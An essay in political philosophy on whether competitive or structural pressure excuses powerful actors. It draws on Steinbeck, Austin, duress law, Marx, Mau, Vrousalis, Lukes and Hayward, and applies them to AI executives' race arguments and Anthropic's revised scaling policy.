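# Does competition excuse the powerful? The plea of structural compulsion from factory owners to AI executives

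## What the plea of compulsion claims

The plea of compulsion is the claim that competition, or some other structure, left a powerful actor no acceptable alternative to what it did. Factory owners have made this claim about wages and hours, governments about weapons, and AI executives about how fast they build AI. Political philosophers, social theorists and lawyers disagree about when, if ever, the plea excuses whoever makes it.

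A well-known version of the plea appears in chapter 5 of John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939). Landowners' agents tell families of tenant farmers to leave. The soil is failing, the tenants are in debt, and one man on a tractor can replace twelve or fourteen families. The agents say they dislike evicting the families but have to. They explain that a man can hold land if he can eat and pay his taxes, but a bank dies without profit. When the tenants answer that a bank consists only of men, the agents deny it, saying that every man in a bank may hate what the bank does, yet the bank does it anyway. They call the bank a monster and say, "Men made it, but they can't control it."

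Later the tractor comes, driven by a neighbour's son who earns three dollars a day. A tenant tells him that he will shoot if the tractor touches the house. The driver replies that he will lose his job if he refuses, that if he is shot another man will be on the tractor long before the tenant hangs, and that there is nothing he can do. The tenant tries to trace the order from the driver's boss to the bank, then to its president and directors, then to somebody in "the East", and gives up: "But where does it stop? Who can we shoot?" The driver thinks there may be nobody to shoot, and he drives through the corner of the house.

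The driver has made three claims in a few sentences, and people who plead compulsion usually run them together in the same way:

- **Cost.** Refraining would cost me my position.
- **Replaceability.** The harm would happen anyway, because someone else would do it.
- **Rules.** I cannot change the rules that make this the thing to do.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. An engineer whom nobody could replace may still lose her job for refusing. A firm with large profit margins may lose little by turning down a contract, even if a rival would take it the next day. A company may face real losses and have rivals ready to step in, but also employ lobbyists who help write its industry's regulations, which weakens its claim that it cannot change the rules. Steinbeck's tractor driver could not have changed farm credit in the 1930s on his own, though drivers and tenants together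 might have had some influence. Steinbeck leaves the bank's directors out of the story, so the reader never learns what they could have changed.

The strength of the plea also depends on which act it is supposed to cover. The driver admits that if he has "an accident" and caves in a house with a family still in it, he might get a couple of dollars extra. The threat of losing his job explains why he ploughs the field, but for the house he has the inducement of a bonus as well as an order. Similarly, the agents mean to take cotton off the land until the land dies and then sell it to families from the East. The bank's need for a profit does not show that this was the only way to make one.

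### Structure and impersonal domination

Social theorists use "structure" to mean the rules, resources and accumulated results of many people's actions that together fix the options open to each of them. In Steinbeck's scene, the structure is a combination that nobody chose as a whole, and it includes the land titles, the tenants' debts, the price of cotton, the bank's need for a return, and the sheriff and troops the agents say they can call.

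Impersonal domination (also called abstract domination) is rule over people by a structure, such as a market, rather than by the will of a particular person. A serf knew who his lord was, but Steinbeck's tenant with the rifle looks for a lord and finds a chain of people who each have orders. The landowners' agents go further and say that the structure rules them too. Steinbeck's narrator partly agrees, saying that all of the owner men "were caught in something larger than themselves". But he also observes that some of them welcomed this real constraint. Some worshipped the mathematics that drove them because it gave them a refuge from thought and feeling, and some were a little proud to be slaves to such powerful masters.

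People can be subject to the same structure without being affected equally. The tenants lose their houses, while the agents advise them to go to California and pick oranges, and then drive home.

The tenant's last word in the argument is that this is not like lightning or an earthquake: men made the bad thing, so men can change it. Theorists call the opposite mistake reification, treating a product of human action as a natural fact that nobody can change. The agents do not quite make it, since they grant that men made the monster and deny only that men can control it. That second step needs an argument of its own, and they give none. (Jean-Paul Sartre would later make compulsion that people have produced themselves a central topic of his social theory.)

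### Justification, excuse and mitigation

If what the agents say about the bank is true, it might justify their actions or excuse them. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin drew this distinction in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956–57). Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but does not accept full responsibility, or any. In Austin's example of a dropped tea-tray, saying that "an emotional storm was about to break out" justifies dropping it as a sensible thing to do, while saying that "there was a wasp" excuses it.

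The agents offer both a justification and an excuse. When they say that the tenant system no longer works and that the land is getting poorer, they begin to justify eviction as the sound course. When they say that they are sorry and that it is the monster's doing, they offer an excuse. Listeners should distinguish the two because they require different evidence. To justify the eviction, the agents must show that it is right, all things considered, for everyone it affects. To excuse it, they can concede that it was wrong and need only facts about the pressure on the people who did it.

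Mitigation lies between justification and excuse, and it reduces blame without removing it. Austin thought that the word could mean partial justification or partial excuse, and he gave provocation as a case where we do not know which we mean. Perhaps the other man roused me so that I was not wholly acting of my own accord, or perhaps his injury to me gave me some right to hit back. Austin also warned that few excuses remove all blame. Most move the speaker "out of the fire into the frying pan", as when the best defence for breaking a dish is clumsiness.

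Austin remarked that someone who pleads that he had no choice in the circumstances was constrained, and so has an excuse or possibly a justification, yet may still accept responsibility. He did not develop the remark, but it counts against the agents' assumption that showing they were constrained is the same as showing that "the bank" did it and they did not.

Austin discussed a creditor who ruins his debtor, and distinguished ruining the man deliberately from ruining him intentionally. Friggieri objected in *J.L. Austin on Excuses* (1985) that it is not at all plain that the creditor is free of responsibility for the ruin. The objection also seems right about Steinbeck's bank, which is in the same position toward its tenants, because anyone who calls in a debt knowing what will follow needs a better defence than the absence of malice. Marcia Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that the two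 kinds of defence both exculpate, unlike diplomatic immunity, but that philosophers have found it hard to agree on how they differ.

### Duress and necessity

In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), a case about prisoners who had escaped from jail and blamed threats and conditions inside, the U.S. Supreme Court described the old common-law distinction between duress and necessity. Duress excused a person who broke the law under an unlawful threat of imminent death or serious injury from another person. Necessity, or choice of evils, traditionally covered cases where physical forces made the illegal act the lesser evil. Someone who destroys a dike because another person will otherwise kill him would plead duress, while someone who destroys it to save more valuable property from a flood would plead necessity.

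Competition fits neither description well. It comes from people, but a rival who undercuts a firm need not be threatening anyone, and it is not a natural force like a flood. The justices noted that modern courts have blurred the old division, but held that under any definition both defences fail if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative. An escaped prisoner must also have tried to give himself up once the pressure ended.

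The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a model statute that lawyers and judges adopted in 1962 and that influenced most American state codes, sets more exact terms. Its duress defence requires unlawful force, or a threat of it, that "a person of reasonable firmness" in the defendant's situation could not have resisted. Losing a job or a market does not qualify. Its choice-of-evils defence is wider because it covers any "harm or evil" to the actor or someone else, but the harm avoided must be greater than the harm that the law in question aims to prevent. Steinbeck's tenant makes this comparison when he sets the driver's wage of three dollars a day against fifteen or twenty families who cannot eat and nearly a hundred people on the road.

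Two more provisions matter for people at the top. A defendant who recklessly put himself where duress was probable loses the duress defence, and New York State Senate's *Section 40.00 Duress* has the same exclusion for those who did so intentionally or recklessly. Choice of evils has a similar but narrower limit, for offences that require only recklessness or negligence. So someone who knowingly entered a ruthless line of business, or helped to make it ruthless, has a weaker plea. The other provision counters the excuse "It's not us, it's the bank." Under the American Law Institute's text, a person is accountable for what he does in a corporation's name as if he had done it in his own.

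Duress excuses people even though they chose to act. The commentary to Hawaii's duress statute, *HRS 702-231*, acknowledges that the conduct results from a conscious decision, but says the law ought not to condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. "I had no choice" is therefore almost never literally true, and it does not have to be. It means that nobody could fairly have asked the speaker to take the other option. Australia's Attorney-General's Department, in its guide to the federal criminal code, adds that people must sometimes endure the threatened harm rather than comply, because giving in has to be a reasonable response to the threat.

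These rules do not decide the bank's case, since the bank broke no law. The agents say the tenants would be the ones breaking it if they stayed. Powerful people mostly plead compulsion for things they were legally entitled to do, so no court tests the plea. The legal defences are still useful as a list of questions: how bad the consequences of not acting would have been, whether the actor had a decent alternative, how the harm avoided compares with the harm done, and how the actor came to be in that position.

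### Explaining is not yet excusing

During the Depression, a group of unemployed people took groceries from a Skaggs store in Anacortes, Washington. At their trial they offered to prove how poor and hungry the county's unemployed were, as both motive and justification. In *State v. Moe* (1933), the judges upheld the refusal to hear this evidence. They wrote that economic necessity had never been a defence to a criminal charge, and that allowing it would leave individuals to take the law into their own hands. The ruling did not depend on doubting that poverty explained the raid. The judges accepted that defendants often invoke economic necessity to lighten a punishment, and later courts quote *State v. Moe* for this contrast between mitigation and defence.

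One can think the ruling too harsh. It rests partly on a worry about what an acquittal would encourage, and someone who is only deciding whom to blame can set that worry aside. But if hunger did not excuse taking groceries, a lender's need for a return will not excuse much without further argument. Steinbeck makes the same point when the driver says that he has a wife and children and that they have to eat. The tenant answers, "That's right," then counts the families who will go hungry and asks, "Is that right?"

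The driver's answers and the tenant's questions are partly about different kinds of responsibility. Someone is causally responsible for a harm if their act brought it about. In the chapter *Responsibility for mistakes*, a speaker who says "Yes, I broke your vase, but I didn't mean to" admits causal responsibility but denies full moral responsibility. Liability is backward-looking responsibility, meaning blame, punishment or compensation for harm an agent caused. An agent can avoid one of these and still face another. Under the Model Penal Code, for example, a justification that defeats a criminal charge does not affect the victim's civil claims. Political responsibility, a term of the philosopher Iris Marion Young, is the forward-looking duty, shared by everyone who takes part in an unjust structure, to join with others in changing it.

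An actor who appeals to replaceability denies causal responsibility, on the ground that his act made no difference. Whether it made a difference depends on how one describes the result. Another driver would perhaps have knocked the house down that week, but this driver knocked it down that afternoon. An actor who appeals to cost denies liability. Even if that appeal succeeds, the driver still caused the damage and may still be obliged to help put things right. The claim about rules bears most directly on political responsibility. It also bears on liability, because an actor who could have loosened the constraint but preferred to keep it is partly responsible for being bound by it.

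So "I had no choice" can be true in one respect and still fail as an excuse. Which of the three claims must be true for the plea to excuse a powerful actor, and if only some are true, how much do they reduce the actor's blame?

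## What structural theories say about the people at the top

The landowners' agents in Steinbeck's novel say that men cannot control what they have made, but they don't explain why. Karl Marx had worked out an argument for this some seventy years earlier. His account of competition is probably the best theoretical support that a factory owner's plea of compulsion has ever had, though he had no wish to defend factory owners.

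In the 1867 preface to *Capital Volume One*, Marx writes that he does not flatter the capitalist or the landlord, but deals with individuals only as "the personifications of economic categories", that is, as people who own capital or land and have the interests that go with owning it. Because he treats the economic development of society as a process of natural history, he considers his standpoint the last from which to blame an individual "for relations whose creature he socially remains", even if that individual has risen above those relations in his own mind. For example, a mill owner who is privately appalled by child labour still has a mill owner's interests and has to sell his cloth.

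### How competition binds each firm

An example in Marx's chapter on relative surplus value (extra profit from making workers more productive, without a longer working day) offers one reason why being appalled should make so little difference. A worker makes twelve articles in a twelve-hour day, and each sells for a shilling (twelve pence). Materials and wear on the tools cost six pence an article. The wage is five shillings a day, and the owner keeps one shilling. Then one owner finds a way to make twenty-four articles in the same day. To attract enough buyers for twice as many, he cuts the price to ten pence.

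The first two columns below follow Marx's figures. The third applies them to a rival who keeps the old method and must match the new price.

| Per worker, per day | Old method, price 12 pence | New method, price 10 pence | Old method, price 10 pence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles made | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Sales | 12 shillings | 20 shillings | 10 shillings |
| Materials and wear | 6 shillings | 12 shillings | 6 shillings |
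| Wage | 5 shillings | 5 shillings | 5 shillings |
| Profit | 1 shilling | 3 shillings | loss of 1 shilling |

The rival can buy the new equipment, lengthen the working day, cut the wage or close. If he only cuts the wage, he has to cut it from five shillings to three to restore his old profit. Once every owner has adopted the new method, the price tends towards nine pence. At that price, with the wage unchanged, each owner is back to a profit of one shilling per worker and starts looking for the next saving. Marx calls this the coercive law of competition.

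Structural theories partly support all three parts of the plea. In these theories, an owner who refrains goes bankrupt, someone else supplies the customers he gives up, and no single owner sets the price.

But the example supports the plea better for some owners than for others. The owner who moved first was already making a shilling and saw a way to make three, so to plead compulsion he has to argue that somebody else was about to do the same. Only the followers face the loss in the third column. Competition sets the price they have to meet, but not how they meet it. An owner with savings or credit can buy the machine, while a poorer one may have nothing to cut except wages, so the wealthier owner has the weaker plea. The mechanism also assumes that buyers will switch to save two pence. A firm with a patent, a cartel or a captive market can avoid the loss in the third column for a long time.

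In the chapter on the working day, Marx extends the argument from machines to hours. He writes that capital disregards workers' health and length of life unless society forces it to take them into account, and that on the whole this does not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist. He adds in a footnote that some pottery owners had themselves asked for a legal limit on hours, since competition kept them from agreeing on one. The exception for compulsion by society matters because a parliament can limit hours for every firm at once, so that no owner loses customers by complying.

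### Collective power that nobody organised

The table shows owners as victims of one another. It also includes a worker, whose wage is the easiest thing for a struggling owner to cut.

The Danish philosopher Søren Mau begins with that worker. The title of his book, *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations* (2021), comes from Marx's phrase for what keeps wage workers at work once violence is no longer needed. Violence threatens people's bodies and ideology shapes what they think, but economic power, as Mau defines it, arranges the conditions they live in so that they have to act in a certain way. Most people own no land or machinery, so they must sell their labour to somebody. They can choose their employer but cannot do without one.

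Mau calls this relation between owners and workers vertical, a term he borrows from the historian Robert Brenner, and calls the relation among competing sellers horizontal. He argues that in the horizontal relation the market transmits commands rather than information, as it does to the owner in the third column. He accepts that this power crosses class lines and that owners are subject to it too. He calls it impersonal in several senses: it is the power of a social logic and not of particular people, it ties workers to no particular boss, and often, as when a price moves, nobody can be said to have exercised it.

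Mau's criticism of some of Marx's interpreters, including Michael Heinrich and Moishe Postone, prevents a factory owner from using all this as a complete defence. These interpreters argue that capitalists' domination of workers derives from a more basic domination of everyone by the market. Mau objects that production for the market becomes general only where most people have to sell their labour, so the pressure on owners presupposes their power over workers. Competition even unites the owners in a sense, because it divides the total profit among them, and Marx called them "hostile brothers" sharing out loot. Owners who complain about the market therefore profit from the same arrangement that puts them under pressure.

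Mau also describes how firms respond to competitive pressure in ways that increase it. They reorganise work so that each worker's skill is useless outside the firm, and they build supply chains that let them move production away from trouble. These steps make workers more dependent and competition sharper. Sartre, too, would describe capitalists as caught in constraints that they keep producing. An owner who cites the pressure is usually adding to it, though one firm's contribution may be tiny, and it would be unfair to hold a single mill owner liable for world trade.

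In *The Capitalist Cage*, the philosopher Vrousalis argues that the owners do not have to plan any of this together. His argument depends on what makes domination structural. Suppose a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. He dominates her, but the domination is only between the two of them. Now suppose that somebody goes around pushing women, and only women, into pits. The man's demand is the same, but it is now part of a pattern of sexist domination. Vrousalis calls whoever or whatever does the pushing the "regulator", which can be a person, a role or a norm. On his account, structural domination always involves a dominator, a dominated party and a regulator. Under capitalism these are mainly the capitalist, the worker and the state that enforces property and contract.

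Vrousalis imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and ten guards to show that people can dominate others without a common plan. Some of the guards are former prisoners who got out through one of the few loopholes. Guards make up about one per cent of the population for as long as the prison lasts, though nobody designed it that way. There is a workable alternative without a prison, in which the prisoners would be better off and the guards worse off, so every guard has an interest in keeping the prison going. Each guard can enforce discipline for his own sake, even while wrongly expecting the next guard to shirk. The guards therefore have collective power over the prisoners without ever forming a shared intention to hold it. Vrousalis then adds a warden, elected by all the guards and prisoners to improve life for everyone, and the guards still make up one per cent.

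The example undercuts one common accusation against people at the top, that they must be conspiring. In Vrousalis's view, though, it does not excuse the guards. He grants that guards are constrained to do things that amount to dominating prisoners, but denies that this makes them unfree. He disagrees with theorists of impersonal domination, arguing that those who say a structure itself dominates people mistake what makes domination possible for the one who dominates. In a shorter summary of the article, Vrousalis allows that someone can hold unjust power without being to blame for holding it, but he warns against excusing the guards along with the prisoners. He leaves open what happens to a guard who resigns, which matters because a guard whose only alternative is a cell has a far better excuse than one who is free to leave.

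Vrousalis's list of capitalism's regulators is also a problem for the plea, because it includes capitalists themselves alongside states and market norms. The same person can act as both a capitalist and a regulator. Similarly, a playground bully who urges her friends to pick on others is not bullying at that moment, but she is making later bullying possible. An employer who cuts wages to match a rival acts as a capitalist. If he also pays for a campaign against a minimum wage, he acts as a regulator, and the rival's prices explain much less of that decision. Vrousalis does not settle whether a regulator must be morally at fault, so his theory identifies conduct that may deserve blame without establishing that it does.

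### What Marx's preface excuses

Marx wrote that he could not make the individual responsible "for relations". On a narrow reading, he means that no mill owner is to blame for the existence of wage labour, because none of them invented it. On a broad reading, capitalists are also not to blame for anything they do as capitalists. An executive who pleads compulsion needs the broad reading, because critics blame him for his own decisions and not for the existence of capitalism.

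The broad reading has some support. Marx writes in the same preface of economic tendencies that work "with iron necessity", and his remarks on the working day concern owners' conduct, specifically how long they make people work. In the 1960s the French philosopher Louis Althusser and his students went further. Marx calls individuals the *Träger* of class relations, a German word that can mean the bearer of a title or a supporting beam. Étienne Balibar, one of those students, concluded that individuals in *Capital* are nothing more than masks, which would mean there is nobody behind the role to blame.

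*The theatre of economic categories*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, disputes this with Marx's own text. In the second chapter of *Capital*, Marx compares people who meet in the market to wearers of "character masks", and a wearer is distinct from the mask. Marx also ridicules the defenders of capitalism for being unable to think of machinery apart from its role under capitalism, and likens them to a slave-owner who cannot think of the worker except as a slave. On this reading, Marx set out to expose the error of confusing people with their economic roles, and Balibar made that error when interpreting him.

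The preface also favours the narrow reading. A page before the disclaimer, Marx praises England's factory inspectors and public health reporters as competent and free from "partisanship and respect of persons", and wishes Germany could find such people. They worked in the same society as everyone else, yet Marx evidently thought it mattered who held their offices. He also tells the ruling classes that their own interests require them to remove every legal obstacle to the development of the working class, advice that would make little sense if they could not act otherwise. He writes that a society cannot leap over the phases of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs".

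In the chapter on the working day, Marx quotes factory inspectors on mill owners who cheated by starting work some minutes before the legal hour, stopping some minutes after it, and cutting into mealtimes. The inspectors described many of these owners as tempted by the profit, not desperate. The owners reckoned they wouldn't get caught and would come out ahead even if fined. The reports do illustrate capital's drive for more labour time, as Marx intended, but competition gave every owner in the district that motive, and not every owner cheated. Competition may explain why hours were generally long, but it does not explain why particular mills exceeded the legal limit.

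So the narrow reading is probably right, and Marx's wording also limits what he excuses. He writes that *his standpoint* can less than any other hold the individual responsible, which leaves room for other standpoints, such as a judge's or a worker's. A person born into a slave-owning family did not create slavery and would be the wrong person to blame for its existence, but he still decides whether to sell a child away from her mother. The structure may mitigate his responsibility for that kind of conduct, to a degree that depends on how close he stood to the third column. Owners have an obvious interest in exaggerating that closeness, as Marx thought the economist Nassau Senior did for the cotton masters when he argued that their whole net profit came from the last hour of the day.

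### Do officials matter?

If the state is the regulator, its officials would seem to have a weaker plea than any factory owner, because no competitor can drive a ministry out of business. But they do face other pressures, such as elections, tax revenue that depends on profitable firms, and investors who can leave. Two Marxists argued for years in *New Left Review* about how far such pressures make the individual official irrelevant.

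Ralph Miliband, who taught politics in England, published *The State in Capitalist Society* in 1969. He showed in detail how far ministers, senior civil servants and judges shared the backgrounds and opinions of business leaders. The Greek theorist Nicos Poulantzas replied in a review that this was not the important point, because the state serves the dominant class by virtue of its place in the system and would do so whoever staffed it. The two men agreed about company managers, however. In *The capitalist state*, Miliband writes that the motives of salaried managers do not set them apart from other capitalists in any fundamental way, and that both he and Poulantzas regarded the "soulful corporation" as a mystification.

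One of Poulantzas's examples was Bonapartism, Marx's name for the regime of Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, who took power in France in 1851 and seemed to stand above the classes. According to Viewpoint Magazine's *Bernstein in Seattle* (2016), Poulantzas suggested that Marx saw this as characteristic of every capitalist state, because it showed that officials' origins and ties to the ruling class could not explain what the state did. Miliband thought the idea politically dangerous. According to Viewpoint, his biographer attributes the growing sharpness of his attacks partly to his experience as a Jewish refugee from the Nazi invasion of Belgium. His 1973 review of Poulantzas was so harsh that Perry Anderson of *New Left Review* asked him to tone it down.

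Miliband objected that if the people who run the state are entirely prisoners of its objective structures, it makes no real difference whether they are constitutional politicians or fascists, yet people who had lived through the 1930s knew that it made an enormous difference.

This seems to refute a strong version of structuralism, though Poulantzas may not have held it. He wanted to explain why states with very different personnel keep protecting capitalism. His explanation allows those states to differ on nearly everything else, including whom they imprison. The encyclopedia article *Miliband–Poulantzas debate* describes his capitalist state as having "a degree of relative autonomy", meaning that it can act against particular capitalists to preserve the system. Such a state has some latitude, so a minister who pleads compulsion has to explain why he had none in his own decision. Poulantzas's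 theory gives him little help, except on the few questions where the survival of capitalism is at stake.

In *The Sociological Imagination* (1959), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills asks when talk of fate is accurate. He calls an event fate when it results from innumerable small decisions by innumerable people, none of whom intended the overall outcome. No group that caused it was compact enough to identify, powerful enough to decide, and well enough placed to foresee the consequences and answer for them. Whether a society is subject to fate in this sense depends on its historical circumstances. The description fits a market of thousands of small workshops rather well, but it fits fewer events as the means of power become more centralised.

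Mills had already argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the United States had centralised those means to an unprecedented degree in large corporations, the military and the executive branch. He pointed to the atomic bombing of Japan, which a small circle decided on, and to Admiral Arthur Radford's 1954 proposal for American air strikes to relieve the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Mills wrote that an argument among a handful of men, not historical necessity, defeated the proposal.

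Mills's argument has a real limit, because a small group of decision-makers may face another small group. Two governments that each arm out of fear of the other can reach an outcome neither wanted, even though only a few people made the decisions. But a few dozen people who know who the others are have ways of reaching an agreement that ten thousand shopkeepers lack, so the appeal to fate is still weaker here than in a market of small workshops.

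### Whether power implies responsibility

*Nobody to Shoot?* (2008), a written dialogue between the political scientist Clarissa Hayward and the sociologist Steven Lukes, takes its title from the tractor driver's guess that there may be nobody to shoot. Hayward and Lukes agree that structures shape what people do without fully determining it, but disagree about whether a structure can be a source of power when no identifiable person is responsible for its effects.

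For Lukes, calling someone powerful is partly a way of holding that person responsible. On his view, an agent has power over an outcome only if the agent could have acted otherwise. People whom structures leave with only one possible course of action are powerless in that respect and simply carry out what the structures require. A chief executive who says he had no choice about a decision is therefore saying that he had no power over it, even if he has power over many other things. Someone who accepts the credit and the salary for a firm's successes will find it hard to say this only about its harms.

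Hayward's main example is housing in older American cities. During the twentieth century, white middle-class families moved to the suburbs, where they found lower taxes and better services, just as many Black Americans were arriving in the cities from the rural South. The cities' tax base shrank while the need for cheap housing grew. Most people would blame a landlord who turned away Black tenants, but few would blame a family for moving. Hayward argues that the people left behind were unfree in a way that human beings had produced and could undo, whether or not anybody was at fault. She wants to count this as power because otherwise those who study power will overlook it.

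She also shows how a decision becomes a structure. For about three decades, until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new American housing. Fewer than two per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans, and the agency recommended covenants that kept neighbourhoods white. Its officials were clearly powerful in Lukes's sense. By 2008 no federal agency discriminated this way, but millions of homeowners had an interest in property values that the old policy had helped to create. A town official who keeps out cheap flats today answers to those owners and competes with neighbouring towns for the same taxpayers. Lukes accepts all of this but replies that the official still has power, though it is limited.

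Lukes fears that people with power will "blame the system", and he illustrates this with Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Senior Pentagon officials hesitated to send combat troops, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld explained that under the Constitution state and local officials were the first responders. In Michigan, the governor asked a county sheriff named Warren Evans to wait for formal requests before sending help. Evans went ahead, saying he could see people dying on CNN and could not in good conscience wait. A sheriff who sends a rescue team takes far less constitutional risk than a president who sends soldiers into a state without its governor's consent. But the comparison does show that some of the constraint officials felt came from their belief that they were constrained. Lukes concludes that where power ends and structure begins is partly a matter of judgement,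 and that observers and the actors themselves will dispute it.

President Bush eventually said that he was responsible "for the problem, and for the solution". Lukes is unimpressed, because Bush did not explain what he and his officials had failed to do during the critical days, and most of the help he promised did not arrive. A leader can accept political responsibility to avoid liability.

Hayward concedes that too much talk of structural constraint can help people who do dominate others evade moral responsibility. She adds that too much talk of culprits benefits some people too. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that splitting a metropolis into many small governments makes people freer by letting them move to the town they prefer. Hayward imagines a present-day follower who defends the resulting inequality because no bad man intended it. If an arrangement can be unjust only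 when a villain is behind it, this inequality escapes criticism.

Bates (2010), in *Re-structuring Power*, argues that neither author in this exchange fully shows how power is present in both agents and structures, and that each framework leaves some cases unexplained. *Agency and structure* (2008) is more directly relevant to excuses. It argues that structural and agent-based accounts can describe the same events without contradicting each other, and that the choice between them reflects what one wants to do about responsibility. If that is right, "the market did it" and "the board did it" may both be true of one factory closure. The plea of compulsion depends on treating proof of the first as disproof of the second.

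### Putting a face on the system

Still, Postone, the interpreter of Marx whom Mau criticises, made a serious argument for leaving the board out of it. In *Anti-Semitism and National Socialism* (1980), he wanted to explain why modern antisemites credit Jews with immense, hidden power, which people do not usually attribute to groups they merely despise.

Postone's explanation of antisemitism starts from impersonal domination. Capitalism rules people through abstractions such as value, money and interest, but it also has a visible side of factories, machines and labour. Many people who suffer under it see the visible side as natural and healthy, mistake the abstract side for the whole of capitalism, and look for somebody who embodies it. In Europe, where Christians had long associated Jews with money, antisemites chose the Jews. Nazi propaganda accordingly praised "productive" industrial capital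 and attacked "grasping" finance. Postone describes a poster on which an honest German worker stands between a fat English plutocrat and a brutal Bolshevik commissar, both of them puppets of a Jew who peers over the edge of the globe. Someone who believes the poster thinks that a secret master controls a system that in fact has none, and that destroying him would free people from it.

Postone's warning is the most troubling objection to the habit of asking who is really behind an economic harm. Steinbeck's tenant, who wants to load his rifle and find the man who is starving him, is an honest victim with a just complaint, but some answers to his question have led to murder. Postone warns that such answers are inaccurate as well as dangerous. A person who explains an interest rate or a mass layoff by the malice of a few financiers has misunderstood how it came about.

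Where the explanation starts matters, though. When Marx called capitalists personifications, he started with an economic relation and treated people as its bearers, whereas the antisemite starts with a people and treats the relation as their plot. Lukes does neither when he asks what Rumsfeld could have done in a particular week. He names an official, an office, a decision and the official's alternatives, so somebody could prove him wrong. Nobody can prove the poster wrong to those who believe it, because the figure behind the globe has no office or recorded decisions to check.

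Refusing to name anyone, on the other hand, protects the people who made the decisions. Postone's own theory can encourage this, because if capitalists' domination of workers is only a derived form of everyone's domination by value, it can seem unimportant who made a particular decision. *Domination and Democracy* (Masin-Peters, 2015), a conference paper on Marx and the American sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois, argues that writers who stress only abstract domination can miss the personal forms it takes, such as a planter's coercion of the people who work his land. Du Bois wrote about both. In *Dusk of Dawn* (1940) he called modern industry a Frankenstein monster whose creators "do not even understand it, cannot curb or guide it". In *Black Reconstruction* (1935) he had named the Southern planters and Northern industrialists who fought over which of them would dominate the freed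 slaves and the poor whites.

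## How AI executives and governments argue that rivals force their hand

The best-known plea from the AI industry predates its author's company, whereas the pottery owners in Marx's footnote were already in business when they complained about competition. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might recruit many of the field's top fifty people. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would earn start-up-style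 pay if it worked, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied that it was "Probably worth a conversation". They and others founded OpenAI that December.

Altman's email rests on replaceability, one of the three claims that Steinbeck's tractor driver ran together. Y Combinator would have lost nothing if Altman had stayed out of AI. He was also offering a justification rather than an excuse, because he thought the new laboratory would leave the world better off. So he needed reasons to think that it would behave better than Google and that a new competitor would not make Google hurry. The nonprofit structure was his answer to the first point, but he had no answer to the second.

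Two years later OpenAI's founders had the same worry about one another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal included avoiding a dictatorship built on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create one. But the company structure under negotiation would have given Musk "unilateral absolute control". They added that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions, which they now thought was wrong. This doesn't show that Altman's 2015 email was insincere, but within two years the people who had entered the race to keep a technology from Google were also arguing about money and control. Outsiders rarely get to see such mixed motives.

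### Why a careful firm says it must be at the frontier

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, makes a more elaborate version of the plea than Altman does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls the founders' view that staying out would deprive people of the technology's benefits or leave authoritarian governments in control of it, while hurrying would be reckless. They looked for a middle way, in which a company builds carefully, succeeds commercially and makes safety something that companies compete on.

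In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) explains how this "Race to the Top" is supposed to work. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he reports, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the idea means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He also acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that its lead speeds up the whole field.

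That admission puts Anthropic in the position of Mau's firms, which respond to competitive pressure in ways that add to it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy induces others to race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) as well as to the top. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, saying in a footnote that the method still works from there, but less powerfully. The argument is therefore a better case for being near the front than for being first.

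Anthropic has also put the plea into a formal policy. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by describing a collective action problem, which no developer can solve alone. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions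 to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still hold back. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match them, and delay if it must. The appendix contains no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the plea describes. The July 2026 version still had an appendix on competitors.

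*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who pushed for the change, responds to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise. It notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that people easily got the impression of a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the earlier text as a commitment to pause and reports that the company's main justification for the new one is the collective action problem.

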